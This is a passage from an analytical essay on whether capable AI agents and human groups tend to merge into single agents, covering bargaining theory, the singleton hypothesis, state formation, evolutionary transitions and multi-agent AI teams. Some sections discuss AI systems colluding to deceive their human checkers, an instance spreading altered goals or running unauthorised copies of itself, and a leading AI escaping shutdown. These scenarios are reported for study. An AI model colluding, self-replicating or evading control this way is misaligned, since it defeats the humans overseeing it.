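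U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each weight w is the priority the group gives to one member. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the result to a machine that acts for several people. Its policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one person better off without making another worse off. When the people have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of this kind.

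In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. For each of them, a whole cake has a utility of 30, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. If the robot gives each person's utility a weight of one half, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot splits it. It gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is above two thirds. Two people with conflicting wishes can therefore share a machine that is a unified agent.

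Harsanyi assumed, however, that the group maximises expected utility. He worked out what form a unified group would take, but did not address whether a group has any reason to unify.

The AI researcher John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that it may have none. Suppose a committee of two changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. It has a gap in its preferences of the kind Thornley described, and no utility function fits its choices. But nobody can take its money by leading it through a circle of trades, because one member would veto a losing step. Wentworth argued that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences without cycles, provided the number of options is finite.

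Financial markets are Wentworth's main example. They are notoriously hard to exploit, yet a market generally has no utility function, because the offers it accepts depend on which traders are rich. If a market of AI traders worked the same way, it could be as hard to exploit as a unified agent without becoming one.

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that committee members can do better by signing a contract that removes the gaps. They use themselves as the example, with these utilities for five pizzas:

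| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before the offers begin, each could agree to give up that veto. They would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

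Whether both gain from the contract depends on the offers they expect. Suppose it shifts 10% of the probability from mushroom to anchovy and another 10% from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 0.2 from the first shift and loses 0.1 from the second, while John loses 0.1 and gains 0.2, so each gains 0.1 overall. If the shifts were 5% and 20%, David would lose 0.1 overall and refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let a random draw decide which vetoes lapse, with the odds set so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. The net effect is to shift probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them want.

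They conclude that groups of utility maximisers have an incentive to keep signing such contracts until the group behaves like a single utility maximiser. This is a better argument for unity than the money pump because it doesn't assume that anyone wants to exploit the group. A group with gaps in its preferences passes up gains it could arrange for itself.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and admit some problems with it. The members consider only the next swap when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. The argument is also hard to reconcile with economists' usual view that most real markets don't behave like a single agent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if that view is right, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts. Few people seem to have done so, which suggests that the contracts are expensive to write and enforce.

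### Would very capable AIs act as one?

The change of mind came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), a market receives two offers. One would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The other would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Each offer makes somebody worse off, so a market with vetoes refuses both. Soares replies that Alice and Bob would accept both if they were clever enough, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them with one more pepper than before.

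They could manage this even without side payments. If they know that a single offer is coming, and that it is equally likely to give Alice $1,000,000 at a cost of $1 to Bob or the reverse, they should agree beforehand to accept whichever comes. Wentworth replies in the dialogue that most real systems don't work like this. The pancreas and the thalamus will never make side deals over the body's energy supply, and the people in today's markets coordinate badly too. Soares accepts this as a description of the present, but expects that AI systems powerful enough to matter will take the gains from coordinating.

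Some people hope to control advanced AIs by having them check one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argues against this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, saying that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". For example, an AI that wants only staples designs a tiny machine, and an AI that wants only paperclips inspects the design for hidden dangers. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the inspector can verify this commitment by examining the designer's code, both gain by deceiving the humans.

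Dai (2008) had proposed a similar idea in *trade or merge?*. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Merging saves some of the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, but raises agency costs, the losses from conflicts of interest within a firm. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because two AIs could build a third to pursue both their goals. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai thought AIs would probably coordinate much more easily than people, perhaps by combining their utility functions.

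If Dai is right, AI would remove one of the main limits on the size of firms. A human company can't rewrite its employees' goals to match its own, but two merging AIs could design their successor's goals.

### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires the members to agree about the facts. Critch and Russell show what goes wrong when they disagree by adding a detail to the cake example. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake.

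No fixed pair of weights gives both of them this much. A robot with fixed weights ignores the colour, except perhaps to break ties, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake. Averaging their beliefs doesn't help either, because a robot that thought red and green equally likely would calculate that the bet gives each owner only 15, and would refuse a deal they both want.

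Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser identified the general problem in 1979, and Philippe Mongin extended the analysis in 1995. Roughly, if members differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group with a single set of each can't respect every unanimous preference unless it adopts those of one member. One could object that some unanimous preferences don't deserve respect, since Alice and Bob agree on the bet for incompatible reasons and at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. Still, both prefer the bet, and they are the ones who have to sign the contract.

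Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a Pareto-optimal machine must do instead. After making the observations *o*, it chooses the action that maximises:

w₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂[U₂]

P₁(*o*) is the probability Alice originally gave to those observations, and E₁[U₁] is the utility she would now expect from the action. The other terms are the same for Bob. The machine calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whoever predicted events better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 90% and 10%. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the machine gives it all to Alice.

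The shift can be drastic over many observations. Suppose that each day Alice gives a probability of 90% to what actually happens, and Bob gives it 60%. After ten days Alice's weight is about 58 times Bob's, which gives her over 98% of the total. She now has almost complete control, although they started as equals and both thought the agreement was fair when they signed it.

Critch's theorem still allows a merger but changes its form. Mathematically, the merged machine acts like one expected-utility maximiser, but a very odd one. It behaves as if either the world works as Alice thinks and Alice's wishes are the right ones to serve, or the world works as Bob thinks and Bob's are. Critch admits that this mixture of fact and value is unnatural. On the four tests of unity, the machine has central direction but no shared beliefs, and its goals change as evidence comes in.

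The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch notes that in practice, Bob may have seen something that Alice hasn't, and Alice might give up some influence over the machine to learn what it was. AI agents that can exchange complete records should have fewer disagreements caused by missing information than people do. Instances of one model also start from the same training, so Harsanyi's simpler formula may fit them fairly well.

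### Secrets and broken promises

A merger also has to leave each side better off than staying separate. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, since any change would make her worse off, but Bob would never agree to it. The parties have to bargain over the weights, and Critch points out that this rewards dishonesty. Alice can exaggerate how well she would do without a deal to get a larger share.

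Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $50 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to $60. Neither knows the other's figure, so the seller may hold out for $65 while the buyer offers $45, and a deal that would have benefited both falls through. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy will produce every worthwhile trade. The theorem already assumes that both sides are perfectly rational. Soares's agents avoid this problem only because each knows what the other wants.

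Critch and Russell add the condition that the parties must remain willing to uphold a contract after its bets have been settled. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from the agreement and has a strong incentive to seize the robot or walk away. Courts often enforce contracts between people, but contracts between governments, or between AIs more powerful than any court, would need some other means of enforcement.

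Yudkowsky's answer to both problems is that AIs could read one another's code. An agent that can inspect its partner's code doesn't have to trust what the partner says it wants or promises to do. But *AGI Ruin* also stresses that modern networks are huge arrays of numbers that nobody understands, so the AIs would need to understand networks that people can't. They would also have to check that the code they are shown is actually running. Yudkowsky explicitly excludes human-level intelligences from the staples example, and the claim is much less plausible for the AI systems that come before superintelligence.

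Past rivalries also count against the general claim that capable parties unite. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an analogy. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to it because they had trouble reaching a bargain. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes a hypothetical pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations have reached. One reader objected that colonial powers in this position fought each other, and that local peoples picked sides. These cases count much less against the claim that AIs able to verify promises would unite, because people can't inspect each other's minds.

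The obstacles are smallest among instances of one model, especially when a single company runs them and can enforce its rules. They are much larger between the AIs of rival companies or states, which keep secrets from each other and have no higher authority to enforce their contracts.

### Agents made of agents

A group might also become an agent while its members remain agents. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit calls for a theory of such cases. For example, a company is an agent, and so are its departments and the people in them. Kulveit uses the same practical test for a group agent as List.

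Kulveit wants mathematics that describes the whole and its parts in the same terms. Voting theory doesn't do this, because it starts with agents and ends with a decision or a contract rather than another agent. A good theory would let the whole and its parts hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company tries to make its employees more loyal. It would also describe a whole that gains agency at its members' expense, or one that treats them kindly. Harsanyi's formula can't express this because it keeps only the members' weights after they merge.

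No such theory exists yet, but a reviewer of Kulveit's essay offered a toy model. Each of two agents can choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. If both toss coins, each may have a good reason, such as believing that the other would exploit a predictable choice. But as a pair they produce all four combinations of heads and tails equally often, and no goal would make this the single best joint plan, so the pair has no intention of its own. It could have one if both chose heads. In this model, a simple test of group agency is whether some goal would make the group's joint choice uniquely best.

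Richard Ngo, the critic of Drexler's services model, proposed a more specific theory in 2025, which he calls coalitional agency. Ngo treats the problems of bargaining as evidence that expected utility is the wrong model for a group. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to its size. A group that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will then either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent between all divisions, so it can't prefer a fair one. They could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Ngo therefore doubts the independence axiom, which rules such preferences out.

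In Ngo's view, agents that want to combine should bargain over how to make decisions, because they can't foresee all the decisions they will face. They should choose procedures that reward honesty. In "I cut, you choose", for example, whoever cuts the cake does best by cutting it evenly, and neither person has to trust the other. Ngo suggests three procedures for a larger coalition. Members would pool their predictions through a betting market, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and settle their values by a vote in which each member's favourite wins with a probability equal to that member's share of the votes. This vote avoids Arrow's theorem because it involves chance. The market's prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals.

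Ngo describes the theory as half-formed, and nobody has proved that agents would choose these procedures. Another gap is that members who can bargain over their votes have a reason to start from extreme positions, so that others will offer them something in return for compromising.

The main objection is that a coalition may not last. Its members could draw lots for a leader and let the winner decide everything, which would turn the coalition into an ordinary unified agent. Ngo replies that choosing a leader at random is very wasteful. In the original cake example, each person can expect 15 if the winner takes the whole cake, but gets 20 if they split it. But the reply depends on a good compromise being available. If half a cake were worth exactly half as much as a whole one, drawing lots would be no worse on average than sharing.

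Ngo accepts that coalitions can collapse into rule by one member, as democracies sometimes collapse into dictatorships, but thinks that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't. This tendency may depend on rulers needing their people's willing work, which they might not need if AI did most of the work. Ngo also concedes that the two kinds of agent would converge if planning were good enough. The chess program Stockfish can ignore every rule of thumb because it calculates so far ahead, and an agent that could plan as precisely in the real world would not need dissenting members. Ngo thinks such planning is well beyond what most people mean by superintelligence. Until agents can plan that well, it is worth listening to a member whose experience suggests that a clever plan will fail, even if that member can't find a flaw in it.

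## Do civilisations move towards unity?

The theorems on merger describe what agents could gain by becoming one, but not how often this happens. Political history is a better guide to that. Five thousand years ago, the largest state covered no more than about 1% of the Earth's land. Today China and India each govern more people than were alive in 1800. If states keep growing, civilisation could end up with one government, and some people expect AI to speed this up.

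### The singleton hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and Bostrom thinks this is more likely than not.

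A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The machine might be almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions while everyone else pursued their own aims. Bostrom also counts some worlds without a government as singletons, such as one where every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values. A world in which everyone followed one detailed moral code that rewarded its followers might also count.

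Bostrom's main argument is historical. People lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, it leads to a singleton. Bostrom thinks that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI could help to create one, while cryptography might make central control harder. A catastrophe could build support for a singleton, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. A singleton could also form if one agency got far enough ahead in AI or nanotechnology to stop the others from catching up.

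A singleton could solve problems that rival powers can't. It could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for space resources, stop whoever first obtains a decisive technology from taking everything, and block evolutionary paths with terrible outcomes. The danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A country with ruinous policies today loses people and influence to its neighbours, and can learn from them. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Trying to create one by force could also start a war.

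The historical argument combines three claims: that people cooperate on an ever larger scale, that the number of sovereign units falls, and that the resulting whole acts as one agent. Each of the first two could be true without the one after it. World trade could grow for centuries without two states merging, and a world state could be too divided to pursue any aim consistently. Bostrom's broad definition makes it easy to overlook the difference between the second and third claims, because it counts separate cultures with matching values as one agency. Of the four tests of unity, those cultures would meet the one for shared goals but might fail the one for a centre.

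### Larger groups and fewer states

The growth of cooperation is hard to dispute. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Last (2015) puts great ape groups at about 50 members at most, human bands and tribes at typically 100 to 250, and the largest farming empires at 10 to 100 million. Last links each jump to a new source of energy and a new way of handling information: hunting with language, farming with writing, and fossil fuels with printing. He suggests that the internet and renewable energy could support a global level of organisation. Three steps are a weak basis for predicting a fourth, and the pairings are inexact, since East Asia had movable type many centuries before any economy ran on coal.

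It is harder to say whether the number of sovereign units keeps falling. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro attributes the fall mainly to war in places where the losers couldn't leave. Carneiro had lived with the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose farming was more productive than that of the Inca. Yet the Kuikuru lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca empire had some ten million. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move and clear new forest. On the coast of Peru, fertile valleys lay between deserts, so the losers had to stay and submit. Villages that kept winning grew into chiefdoms and then into states.

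The Nile valley, the Valley of Mexico and Crete fit this theory well. The Maya lands had no such natural barriers, so Carneiro added that crowded neighbours can also block escape, though more slowly. This addition is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. Carneiro estimates that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC and had fallen to 193 by 2005. He calls the trend towards a world state "irresistible", but thinks it would take hundreds or even thousands of years.

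A simple count gives Tuvalu as much weight as China. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, instead uses an effective number of states, which gives large ones more weight:

N = A² / Σ Aᵢ²

Aᵢ is the area of each state and A is the total land area. If four states held 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, the effective number would be 3.0. By this measure the world had perhaps a million political units before the first states formed. The number fell to about 600 at the height of the Persian empire, 30 under the Mongols, and 9 in 1925, when the British empire was at its largest. By 1995 it had risen to 24.

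Taagepera fitted the whole decline with N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019*t*), where *t* is the year AD. On this curve the number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. Individual values differ from the curve by up to a factor of ten, so the date is very uncertain, although Taagepera thought a world state before 2600 highly unlikely.

Other scholars have obtained quite different dates. Taagepera reports forecasts by Raoul Naroll in 1967, Louis Marano in 1973 and Carneiro in 1978. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) extended the growth trend of the world's largest state. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, another chapter of the same book, updated the effective numbers.

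| Forecast | What it extends | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Growth of empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | About 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased*, 2024 | Effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
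| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Share of the largest state | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |

Naroll assumed there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. The dates in the table differ by about 3,000 years, and Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions.

The anthropologist Paul Roscoe makes the more basic criticism that such forecasts depend on what the forecaster counts as a polity and as unification. Taagepera in effect counts the coloured patches in historical atlases and fills the blank areas with small groups that each controlled about 100 square kilometres, so the early part of the curve is largely an assumption. Roscoe also argues that power can rest on different kinds of resource, so there may be several kinds of global unification. For example, the world could have one financial system but many armies.

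The answer also depends heavily on whether we measure by land or by population. By population, the effective number of states was already down to about 5 around AD 100, largely because so much of humanity lived in China. It was about 5 again after 1800, and had risen to 15 by 1995. So by this measure, there has been no clear progress towards unity for 1,900 years. Taagepera also points out that empires often set size records by taking in desert, steppe and tundra, and almost no unclaimed land is left.

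### Why states multiplied after 1945

The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 now, according to *UN Member States on the Record*. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) reports 125 sovereign states in 1820, 54 in 1914, 76 in 1949 and more than 190 in recent years. The fall during the nineteenth century fits Bostrom's trend, but the rise since the Second World War doesn't.

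The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of states by a trade-off. A large state can spread the cost of courts, defence and roads over more taxpayers. But all its citizens have to live under the same laws, and the more varied they are, the more of them will dislike those laws. A simplified version of their 1997 model places the world's people evenly along a line of length 1 and divides it into countries of length *s*, each with its government in the middle. The average cost per person is:

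C(*s*) = *k*/*s* + *a* × *s*/4

Here *k* is the fixed cost of a government, *s*/4 is the average distance between a citizen and the government, and *a* is how much citizens mind that distance. Distance can mean differences in language or religion as well as miles. The cost is lowest when *s* = 2√(*k*/*a*). If *k* is 0.01 and *a* is 16, the best size is 0.05, which gives 20 countries. If a threat of war raises *k* to 0.04, the best number of countries falls to 10. One world state would be best only if *k* were at least 2, which is 200 times its original value, or if people minded distance much less.

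In E-International Relations' *What’s Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, Alesina and Spolaore argue that three changes have made small states more attractive. Democratic governments find it harder to hold unwilling regions by force. Peace and alliances have made defence cheaper. Open trade means that a small country no longer needs a large home market, so Singapore can be richer than Brazil. The European Union also makes it easier for a region to leave a member state, since Catalonia needs Spain less when the EU provides the common market. Democracy may also lead to too many states. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, notes that people far from the centre may vote to leave even when staying would be more efficient overall, unless someone compensates them for staying.

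Gancia and colleagues ask why growing trade first made states larger and later made them smaller. Borders obstruct trade, so they become more costly as trade grows. At first, the cheapest way to remove them is to enlarge the country, because a second level of government costs too much. As countries grow, more people live under a government that doesn't suit them. Eventually, small countries with their own cultural policies inside a large economic union work better. In this model, cooperation keeps growing while the number of states first falls and then rises.

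Supporters of the long-term trend can reasonably reply that decolonisation has hidden a continuing move towards larger polities. *Global State Formation* argues this, citing the succession of leading powers from the Dutch to the British to the United States. Large states also remain large, and Taagepera's effective number rose far less than the UN's membership did. But the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch points out that, apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since 1945, when a norm against taking territory by force began to replace the convention of conquest. If Carneiro was right that war did most of the unifying, the main cause of the trend has been weaker for eighty years, though it could strengthen again.

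### Did division help Europe?

Some historians think unity can hold a civilisation back. In *Escape from Rome*, Walter Scheidel argues that large empires kept forming in many parts of the world, and that the modern economy owes more to Europe's failure to rebuild Rome than to anything else. In Stanford News's (2019) summary, the lack of an imperial monopoly left Europeans free to compete, experiment and collaborate.

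The economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that division worked because ideas could still cross borders. According to Times Higher Education's *A Culture of Growth*, he argues that thinkers who met resistance in one country could take refuge in another, and that courts competed to host the best of them. VoxEU cites Galileo, whose banned books reached readers through presses in Protestant Strasbourg and Leiden. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam printed "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. Scholars across politically divided Europe formed a single community, reading and criticising one another's work.

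This is one case, and historians have proposed many other explanations for it. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Koyama's review essay on Scheidel's book, lists a century of writing on Europe's fragmentation. Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before its economy took off, and India was often divided too but had no industrial revolution. Division also brought frequent and terrible wars. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) attributes Europe's lasting division and China's tendency to unify mostly to geography. In its model, which simulates wars over small areas of land, either the shape of the terrain or the location of good farmland is enough to produce the difference.

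Even if division speeds up innovation, that may not prevent a singleton. A stagnant empire eventually suffers when it meets a more inventive rival, as China did in the nineteenth century, but a world state could stagnate for a very long time without meeting one.

### Large states are not well-unified agents

A ruler who conquers a territory still has to get its people to obey. Carneiro describes the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, which left defeated chiefs in charge of their own people. By 1560 one of these chiefs had stopped paying tribute, and Coosa asked visiting Spaniards to help bring the rebels back. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, replaced the lesser chiefs with his own brothers, half-brothers and sons.

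Large empires needed other methods. According to Taagepera, Persia used relay stations to speed up messages, and China divided authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. These methods helped rulers control more territory but not keep it longer. Large polities have typically spent about 130 years at more than half of their peak size, and that figure has not changed in 5,000 years. On the four tests of unity, states have become much more centrally directed, but their members still do not reliably put the whole first.

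### How groups became organisms

Evolution has produced much more complete mergers. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes steps in which things that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. Free-living bacteria became the mitochondria that power our cells. Single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies with workers that rarely or never breed. Biologists have identified several conditions that made these mergers possible.

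Relatedness is one of them. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others tends to spread when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the one it helps, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. Costs and benefits are in numbers of offspring. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. The cells of a body all descend from one fertilised egg, so *r* is 1 and a skin cell can die for the body whenever the body gains more than the cell loses.

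The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells. When food runs out, the cells gather into a stalk with spores on top, and about a fifth of them die to form the stalk. Because unrelated strains can join the same group, some cheat by producing more than their share of the spores. Roberta Fisher and colleagues (2013) compared many species and found that groups that grow from a single cell tend to have more kinds of cell, and are more likely to have sterile cells, than groups that form when separate cells gather.

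Groups can also suppress conflict among members who are less closely related. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*, where *n* is the number of males that the queen mated with. With one mate this is 0.375, so a worker would pass on more of her genes if the colony raised other workers' sons instead of the queen's. With ten mates it is 0.15, so she passes on more by eating the other workers' eggs. Queens mate with many males, and workers do eat each other's eggs. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

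Division of labour then makes the merger hard to reverse. A liver cell can't survive on its own, and in humans only eggs and sperm pass genes to the next generation, so the other cells have little to gain by separating from the body.

Cancer occurs when this control fails. A cell acquires mutations that let it and its descendants multiply at the body's expense, even though they began as near-perfect copies of their neighbours. Athena Aktipis and colleagues (2015) described cancer as cheating on the rules by which a body's cells cooperate, such as when to divide, when to die and how to share resources, and found cancer-like growths in many branches of multicellular life. Close relatedness at the start is therefore not enough to keep cells cooperating, and large, long-lived animals need continual policing.

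Biologists disagree about whether human societies belong on the list of major evolutionary transitions. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included them because language gave people a new way to pass on information. Stephen Stearns asked in 2007 whether humans are stalled partway through a transition from individual to group. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* explains the rise of large societies by selection at two levels and quotes a summary by D. S. Wilson and E. O. Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." On this account, war between societies could favour people who make sacrifices for their own side.

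This may explain why soldiers fight, but it doesn't make a country an organism. Most citizens are barely related, nearly all of them can have children without the state's permission, and many can emigrate. Human societies resemble beehives much more in how they police their members than in how they limit who reproduces.

### What copying changes

AI developers can meet the relatedness condition more easily than any ruler could. Powhatan filled important posts with his brothers and sons, but all the instances of an AI model start from the same trained network, much as the cells of a body start from one egg. In 2010 the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that if human brains could be copied in software, groups of copies could form "superorganisms" whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman also suggested that an organisation could test one mind for loyalty and then copy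 it into every important post.

But Hamilton's rule applies to creatures shaped by natural selection, while an AI instance gets its goals from training and instructions. If a buyer and a seller each hire an instance of the same model to bargain for them, the two copies have opposing goals. Copies that each valued their own survival would also compete for the same computers. Copying produces unity only when the copies share a goal about the state of the world, not about the particular instance. AI agents have already sacrificed their own tasks in a few cases, but this doesn't show that a model has such a goal.

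Copies can also change as they accumulate different memories and receive different instructions, and they may read text written to manipulate them. The nearest thing to cancer would be an instance that spread its altered goals to others, or used the company's computers to run unauthorised copies of itself. A developer can usually stop an instance and restart from the original network, which is a better repair than any a body can make. That works only if someone notices the fault in time, and restarting would not fix a flaw in the original network.

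AI could also shift the economics of borders towards either smaller or larger states. If it made government cheaper, *k* would fall in Alesina and Spolaore's model and small states would become more viable. If it allowed a large state to adapt its laws to each district, *a* would fall and large states would become more attractive. Better surveillance, AI soldiers and AI officials would also help rulers hold on to regions that wanted to leave.

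None of this unites rival companies or governments. Ants in one colony may act almost as a single organism and still fight neighbouring colonies, and several highly unified AI systems could compete in the same way. They would form a singleton only if they merged or one defeated the rest.

### Could one AI project outrun the others?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Little happened as the builders piled up uranium, until each fission caused very slightly more than one further fission and the reaction began to double about every two minutes. The first AI project to cross a similar threshold might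 leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky also pointed out that humans are enormously more powerful than chimpanzees, though their brains have much the same structure.

Hanson agreed that AI could make the economy grow far faster, but expected many parties to share in the growth. Farming and industry had sped up growth enormously, yet no single village or factory had taken over the world, because others copied the new methods, bought them or joined in. He thought most progress comes from many small improvements, which no one team can produce alone. His example of a project that tried to improve itself was the 1960s laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, where the team used its own tools to build better ones. The laboratory produced several important inventions but never dominated the industry.

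The disagreement turns partly on how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. Suppose two projects have abilities of 1.1 and 1. If each grows in proportion to its ability, the leader will always be 10% ahead. If each grows in proportion to the square of its ability, because cleverer systems also find better ways to improve, a small lead can become huge:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²

With *t* in years, the leader's ability reaches 110 after 0.9 years, while the follower's reaches only 10. Real projects would run into limits on computing power and experiments. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, whereas Hanson thought it would learn a great deal.

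Some of the feedback has begun. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. So far this has not allowed any developer to pull away from its rivals. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. By December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

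Rivals also learn from the leaders, as Hanson expected. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that one American official saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while others familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

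Not every company is close to the front, however. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so public scores may understate the gap. A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. METR estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead could handle tasks nearly four times as long.

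The evidence up to late 2026 therefore favours Hanson, but it comes from a period in which people still directed the research. Yudkowsky's forecast was about what would happen once AI could do that research by itself. Even then, a project with a large lead would have to turn that lead into control over companies and armed governments before they could copy its work or shut it down.

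## Do teams of AI agents do better than one?

If an organised team of AI instances can do much more than any one of them alone, that is a strong practical reason for advanced AI to take a collective form. Several studies since 2025 have compared teams of AI agents with single agents. The results depend heavily on the kind of task, and some of the most impressive come from teams that also used far more computing power than the single agents.

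### A lead agent with helpers

Claude's research feature, released in 2025, works as a small team of agents. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent plans how to answer the question and starts helpers, usually three to five. The helpers search for different parts of the answer at the same time and report what they find. The lead agent then sends out more helpers or writes up the result, and a final agent adds the citations.

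On an internal test of research questions, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40 would become about 76. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

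The team also used much more computation, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem.

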